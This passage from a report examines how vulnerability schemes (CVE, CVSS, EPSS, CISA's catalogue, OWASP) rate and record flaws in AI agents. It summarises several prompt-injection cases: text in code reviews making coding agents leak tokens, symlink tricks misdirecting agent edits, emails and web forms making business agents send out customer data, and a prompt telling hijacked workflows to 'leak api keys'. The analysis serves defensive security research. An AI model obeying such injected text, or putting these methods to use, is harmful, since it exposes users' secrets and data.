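But the CVE rules excuse a user's change only if it is well documented or commonly understood. Developers probably understand that trusting a folder lets its code run, but far fewer would expect their assistant to follow instructions in the name of a file they never opened. They also have to trust most folders to get work done, and the attacker's file may already be in a project when they download it. Some of the assistant's actions need approval, but Tenable points out that users may approve them quickly without fully understanding them.

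### Bounties paid without a CVE

Vendors sometimes acknowledge a report's value by paying for it but don't issue a CVE. Researcher Aonan Guan used text in code changes, bug reports and comments to take over three agents on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. He got each agent to reveal keys or access tokens. All three companies paid him, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web.

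Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* cites Guan's own timeline as showing that Google paid $1,337. GitHub had first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 when Guan confirmed that it could. It then revised the security section of its documentation.

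Other flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI have CVEs, so the companies do not refuse them for coding agents as a matter of policy. One difference may be how the agent got access to the keys. By default, GitHub does not give secrets such as these to automated jobs triggered by an outsider's proposed code change. To provide them, a customer has to choose a different trigger, which looks like a non-default change by an authorised user. But most agent integrations need that trigger to work. The numbering authority should also consider common use cases when it judges a default, and customers have little choice about a setting that nearly all of them have to change.

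Whatever Anthropic intended by changing its documentation, a risk described in the manual is easier to treat as the customer's responsibility under the CVE rules. Customers who set up the tool before the change had no particular reason to read the manual again.

### Who is better placed to narrow the access

The case for treating excessive access as the vendor's flaw depends mainly on how many customers keep the default settings. Suppose 1,000 companies use the mail assistant, 900 never change its settings, and each company receives one hostile email. Using the earlier figures, that email costs a company an average of $10,000 with wide access and $100 with narrow access.

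| Default | Companies with wide access | Expected loss, all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 900 | $9.01 million |
| Narrow | 100 | $1.09 million |

The vendor prevents nearly $8 million of expected loss with one decision when it ships the narrow version. A public CVE with a high score gives it a reason to do so, because customers and competitors can see the entry. But Salesforce changed its default without one, so bad publicity can have a similar effect.

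Vendors are also to blame when customers cannot tell how much access they are granting. Tenable built a travel agent in Copilot Studio with an action called "get item", which sounds like a way to look up one booking. When somebody asked for several bookings, the agent ran the action several times and returned other customers' card details. The action did fetch one item at a time, but a person building the agent could not tell from the name that it would do so for anyone, as often as they asked. Under the CVE rules, surprising behaviour like this would count against the vendor if it came from a default setting.

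The second row of the table supports the other side. Once the default is narrow, $1 million of the remaining $1.09 million comes from the 100 companies that widened the access, and only they can reduce that amount. They may have good reasons for widening it, and the vendor doesn't know whether a given agent writes sales summaries or audits the whole company's accounts. Removing the wide option would protect a customer whose agent writes summaries, but it would also stop an auditing agent from doing its job.

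A vendor's fix can also leave the agent's access unchanged. In 2025 the security company Zenity Labs copied a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, and used an email to make the copy send out customer data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The fix was apparently a filter that recognised the attack. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* warned that attackers could reword the attack, and suggested that companies limit who may build agents and review each agent before it is published. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* also put some responsibility on the customer, noting that McKinsey had let any incoming email trigger its agent.

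Treating every broad permission as a vulnerability could also have perverse results. A vendor could ship an agent with almost no access, then instruct customers in the setup guide to turn everything on. The agent would avoid a CVE because its default is safe, but most installations would still have excessive access. GitHub's trigger shows that a safe default protects few people if the product needs a different setting to work.

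Vendors and customers can share responsibility, and the CVE rules already provide a basis for dividing it reasonably. Vendors should be responsible for defaults, for permissions that allow more than customers would expect, and arguably for any setting the product needs in order to work. Customers should be responsible for access they knowingly widened, but the rules do much less to make them aware of that responsibility.

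### What disappears when nobody records it

Vulnerability scanners look for products and versions listed in CVE records. The Next Web notes that without a CVE, scanners will not flag Guan's attacks, and that companies still running an old version of one of the agents may never learn that it is exposed. A security team also has no identifier to put in a ticket or ask the vendor about.

Other public lists do not fill the gap. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, covers both ShareLeak and PipeLeak, whether or not they have a CVE. The entry is useful to people who study AI incidents, but a scanner cannot match a news summary against a company's installed software.

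A researcher can challenge a vendor's silence. Once PipeLeak was public, Capsule could have asked Salesforce for a CVE and, if Salesforce didn't assign one, taken the question to a supervising body. That body might still have ruled against Capsule on the grounds that the excessive access came from the customer's configuration. There would then be no vendor flaw to record, and the CVE list would not cover the customer's settings.

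The consequences of this gap became clearer in September, when Zenity Labs published another attack on Agentforce, SalesBleed. It started from the same kind of public form as PipeLeak, but the data left through web addresses that the agent displayed, so the new confirmation step for emails did not stop it. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Salesforce closed that route in August. Zenity had asked only for company names and deal sizes, but said the injection could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. If a customer had learned from a record of PipeLeak in April that this tool reached too much, and had restricted it, they would also have lost less data to SalesBleed.

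## Do the ratings agree with each other and with real attacks?

The published score for an agent flaw may depend on who calculated it. A rating is reliable if different raters reach the same result. If two analysts score the same flaw 6.5 and 9.3, at most one of those scores can be a good guide. But analysts could all agree on a score that has nothing to do with attacks, so a rating also needs predictive validity, which means that the flaws with higher scores are the ones that attackers later use or that cause the largest losses.

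### Microsoft and the NVD on 40 flaws

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares Microsoft's ratings of 40 flaws, including EchoLeak, with those of the NVD's analysts. Each version 3.1 vector has eight metrics, which gives 320 values to compare. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on 263, or 82%.

That sounds like good agreement, but a score depends on the whole vector, and only 8 of the 40 vectors were identical.

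| Metric | Flaws with different values | Direction of the NVD's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0 | |
| Attack complexity | 5 | High to Low in all 5 |
| Privileges required | 10 | None to Low in 6, Low to None in 4 |
| User interaction | 7 | Required to None in 6 |
| Scope | 13 | Changed to Unchanged in 12 |
| Confidentiality | 5 | Raised in 3, lowered in 2 |
| Integrity | 7 | Raised in 2, lowered in 5 |
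| Availability | 10 | Raised in 8, lowered in 2 |

Scope, which accounts for most of the gap between EchoLeak's two scores, was the least consistent metric. Microsoft claimed a scope change for 13 flaws, and the NVD accepted just one of those claims. The two sides still agreed on scope for 27 of the 40 flaws, but mainly because "unchanged" is the usual answer. Two raters who chose "changed" as often as these two did, but at random, would agree about 66% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

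kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa is (0.675 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658), or about 0.05, for scope and about 0.55 for attack complexity. For an agent flaw, scope records whether the attacker crossed from the agent into something like a mailbox or file store. These raters therefore agreed least on the metric that should capture this part of the agent's access.

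The NVD's stated reasons suggest that its analysts often lacked information. For all 12 rejected scope changes, they wrote that they could not identify a security boundary that the attack crossed. In six cases they changed user interaction from "required" to "none" because they found no mention of user interaction, which is probably what happened with SearchLeak too. Vendors could avoid many of these disagreements by stating in their public descriptions which boundary the attack crosses and any user interaction it requires.

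Missing details can raise or lower a score. The NVD raised 13 impact values because it saw no stated limit on the damage. It lowered 8 because it saw no mention of the kind of damage they measure, and it both raised and lowered values for one flaw, CVE-2025-47963.

When deciding whether to lower attack complexity, the analysts looked for a race condition, a secret specific to the installation, or an attacker positioned between two machines. A prompt injection that works only occasionally involves none of these, so the NVD might well rate it as low complexity.

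These 40 flaws come from Microsoft's products in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Newer comparisons will also be harder because NIST no longer routinely adds a second score.

### The same flaw in several coding agents

The security company Wiz found a weakness it named GhostApproval in six coding agents, so several vendors had to rate nearly the same flaw. A malicious code repository contains a symbolic link, a file that points to another file elsewhere on the machine. The agent appears to edit a harmless project file but changes something outside the project, such as the list of keys that allow someone to log in to the computer. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

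Differences between the products explain some of this. Amazon's agent changed the file before offering to undo the change. But Cursor and Claude Code both asked for approval while showing the misleading file name. Cursor issued a CVE, while Anthropic did not accept the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic has since fixed it by making Claude Code check where such links lead.

Cursor handled another flaw similarly. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor took three days to fix a bug that let a repository run commands before the user had decided whether to trust it. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", a label that bounty programmes normally use for reports that need no action.

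### Four schemes and 56 attacks in 2024

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) is an early comparison of four rating schemes, applied to 56 published attacks on language models. The sample has eight attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, two kinds of jailbreak and the extraction of training data. The paper came out in December 2024, before most of the agent attacks discussed here.

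The four schemes were CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages five scores out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating is older and broader than AIVSS and includes factors such as the attacker's skill and the victim's financial loss. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) did the rating. The researchers averaged their answers and reviewed the reasoning behind them.

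Many of the values hardly varied. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a public proof of concept under SSVC. All eight model extraction attacks got one of two CVSS vectors, which differed only in attack complexity and scored 6.8 or 8.6. All eight were also in SSVC's most urgent category. For five of the seven attack types, the standard deviation of DREAD's damage scores was less than 10% of their average.

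Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing schemes cannot adequately distinguish between attacks on language models. They recommended giving metrics such as attack complexity more levels, adding factors that reflect the model and its data, and using attack success rates.

Low variation is weak evidence for the study's conclusion. If nearly all the attacks arrive over a network, a good scheme should give them the same attack vector. Some CVSS scores also varied widely, from 5.3 to 9.3 for the eight poisoning and backdoor attacks. The study had no separate measure of how much harm each attack could do, so it couldn't show whether similar scores were a mistake.

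The AI raters are another weakness. The researchers tested them on nine older CVEs that people had already scored. The AI ratings matched the whole CVSS vector for seven, but every SSVC value for only one. The models may have seen the published CVSS vectors during training. Averaging three models' ratings can also hide wide disagreement, like that among the four models in *SkillVetBench*.

Researchers have since built schemes for agents, including AIVSS and SARS, which add some of the context that the 2024 study called for. Model developers now regularly publish attack success rates, but neither AIVSS nor SARS uses a measured rate or derives its weights from attack data.

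### What EPSS predicts for EchoLeak

CVSS measures severity, so its scores could be right even if they didn't predict attacks. FIRST has a separate system for prediction, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes an EPSS score as the modelled probability that attackers will exploit a CVE within 30 days. FIRST updates these estimates daily.

On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak had an EPSS value of 7.17%, according to GCVE. Most CVEs have a much lower probability, so this put EchoLeak in the 94th percentile. If the 96,000 new CVEs forecast for this year had the same distribution, about 5,400 would still rank above it.

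CISA's June 2025 entry, which records no exploitation, is compatible with the EPSS value. If EPSS estimates are accurate, attackers will exploit about 7 of every 100 CVEs with this value in the next month. A single CVE therefore can't show whether EPSS is accurate.

A better reason to doubt the 7% is that Microsoft hosts Copilot and has fixed the flaw, so attackers have no unpatched copies to find. The original email should no longer work, and the chance of a successful attack should be close to zero. Yet a company that worked through its CVEs in order of EPSS score would reach EchoLeak early and find no patch to install.

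EPSS also gives each CVE one worldwide probability. It doesn't estimate the loss, so the wide and narrow mail assistants would get the same value if they had the same flaw.

### Agent flaws that attackers have used

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. CISA sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to deal with them and advises other organisations to use the list when deciding what to fix first. The list includes several flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and one in n8n, which automates workflows and can connect them to AI models.

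| CISA's warning | Product | CVE | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Lets a stranger run code |
| March 2026 | n8n | CVE-2025-68613 | Runs code hidden in a workflow expression |
| March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Lets a stranger run code |
| July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | Doesn't check who owns a workflow |
| August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Lets a stranger run code |

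None of these five flaws required manipulating a model, though they are not a full count of the agent products in the catalogue. They are ordinary software flaws in products that run agents. In the March Langflow flaw, for example, the server passed text from a web request straight to a function that runs it as code, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Actively Exploited n8n RCE Bug as 24,700 Instances Remain Exposed* (2026) reports that the n8n flaw did require an account.

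The July flaw comes closest to an attack with both conditions. Anyone with a Langflow account could run another user's workflow by supplying its identifier. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that an attacker did this and then sent the hijacked workflows a prompt to "leak api keys". The workflows often contained passwords and keys for other systems, so the attacker benefited from the agents' access. But the attacker got in through a missing ownership check, before sending the prompt.

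The same attacker put far more effort into the March flaw, which gave direct control of the server. Researchers at the security company Sysdig, who watched the attack, called the July flaw "a two-request afterthought". An attacker who can run code on the server has little reason to manipulate a model.

At least four of the five flaws are Critical on CVSS. This doesn't show that high scores predict attacks, because the catalogue leaves out flaws that scored just as high but that nobody exploited, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3. CISA also added an Apache Tomcat flaw that scored only 7.5 on the same day as the August Langflow flaw, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026).

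The same article describes an attacker who used an AI agent to look for targets. The agent tried the March Langflow flaw, which was rated 9.8, but failed because the target's configuration was too restrictive. It then searched for other flaws. One failed attack proves little, but supporters of rating the deployment would expect this kind of result.

Counts of attacks on AI products depend on which products qualify as AI. Callahan's *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure* counts three of the seven flaws that CISA added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September 2026 as flaws in AI products. One was in LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models. The other two were in Starlette, a general-purpose framework for web applications, and Artifactory, a general-purpose store for software packages.

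### OWASP's votes and incident records

OWASP has compared experts' opinions with a larger set of records. Its Top 10 for language model applications used to be based on practitioners' votes. In the 2026 edition, votes count for 75% and incident data for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

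Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the two sources agreed:

| Risk | Votes | Incident data | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Agrees with the data | Agrees with the votes | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Supports a higher rank | Supports a higher rank | 3, up from 6 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7, up from 9 |

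Prompt injection and excessive agency closely match the two conditions of an agent attack, a manipulated model and excessive access. The incident data supports the experts' concern about access but not their ranking of manipulation.

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that few attacks succeed because companies work hard to prevent them. This may be partly true, but it is hard to test because it makes a low count a sign of danger. Skilled testers still often got through in 2026, so defences alone probably don't explain the low count. If they did, poorly defended products should have many more recorded attacks than well-defended ones, which OWASP could check.

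A weighted average of the ranks would not have put prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Information disclosure, second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals, or made an exception.

Some of its records are not attacks, because a vulnerability database lists flaws that people found, often researchers who harmed no one. The 25% weight therefore adds evidence about which problems people report, only some of which led to losses. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, so the 2026 ranking was not designed to cover everything an agent might do.

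### Why attacks on agents are easy to miss

All three sources depend on public records. EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only flaws with CVEs, so neither can include PipeLeak, Aonan Guan's attacks on coding agents or flaws in companies' in-house agents. OWASP's AI-harm database may include some of these cases, but only if someone makes them public.

Attacks on hosted services are also harder for outside researchers to observe. Sysdig could watch attackers exploit Langflow because customers run it on their own machines, where outsiders can monitor the traffic. For Copilot, Microsoft has most of the relevant logs. When an email makes an agent leak data, the activity may look normal even to the customer, because the agent was supposed to read files and send messages.

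Disclosure timing also matters. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that attackers worked out how to exploit the March Langflow flaw from its public advisory and began within 20 hours. Microsoft fixed its service before publishing EchoLeak's record, so the record could not lead to a similar rush of attacks. Hosted flaws may therefore seem less attractive to attackers than they were before the fix.

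Classification can also make prompt injection look rarer than it is. Microsoft titled EchoLeak's record an information disclosure vulnerability, although the one-sentence description mentions command injection. OWASP's classifiers could reasonably have put such a record under either disclosure or prompt injection, and each one they put under disclosure would be missing from the prompt injection count.

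Finally, a useful score can appear to predict attacks badly because people act on it. If customers patch quickly because a vulnerability is rated Critical, attackers find fewer targets, and the rating looks like a false alarm in later data.

### How researchers could test a rating scheme

A fair test would start with a fixed set of agent flaws, perhaps 60, each with a full technical description. The set should include reports that vendors rejected or left without a CVE, so that it isn't limited to flaws on the CVE list. Some attacks should appear twice against the same agent, once with wide access and once with narrow access.

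The raters shouldn't know the vendor, the published score, the other raters' answers or whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Researchers would randomly assign raters to schemes, with several raters for every flaw, and measure agreement with kappa. Half the raters could work from the full description and half from a one-sentence public summary. If the full description greatly improved agreement, missing information would be the likely cause of disputes like those between Microsoft and the NVD. If it didn't, the metrics would need clearer definitions.

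Researchers could test the ratings against exploitation over the following year by calculating how often a randomly chosen exploited flaw has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. The result would be about 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect ones. But if attackers use only 5% of the flaws, a set of 60 would contain about three exploited ones, too few to separate good schemes from bad. Researchers would need about 600 flaws to expect 30 exploited ones. Even then, AIVSS could hardly beat CVSS on this measure if the two ranked flaws as similarly as they do in OWASP's own examples.

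Measuring the loss in test attacks would be more practical. Researchers could build copies of real deployments with invented data, give skilled attackers the same time and number of attempts against each, and record what they steal, change or disable. Every flaw would produce a result, even if the attackers failed. The researchers could measure how often manipulation succeeds separately from the loss per success, then compare each scheme with the quantity it is meant to rate. CVSS scores should mainly follow the loss per successful manipulation, while risk ratings should follow that loss multiplied by the manipulation rate.

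Such a test could help with specific disagreements. For example, the mail assistant that reads one mailbox and sends mail unprompted is Critical on Microsoft's table but only 6.5 on CVSS. The researchers would have to decide in advance what a stolen mailbox or salary file is worth, since they could otherwise pick values that favour one scheme. They would also need the vendors' logs to check the results against real attacks on hosted agents.
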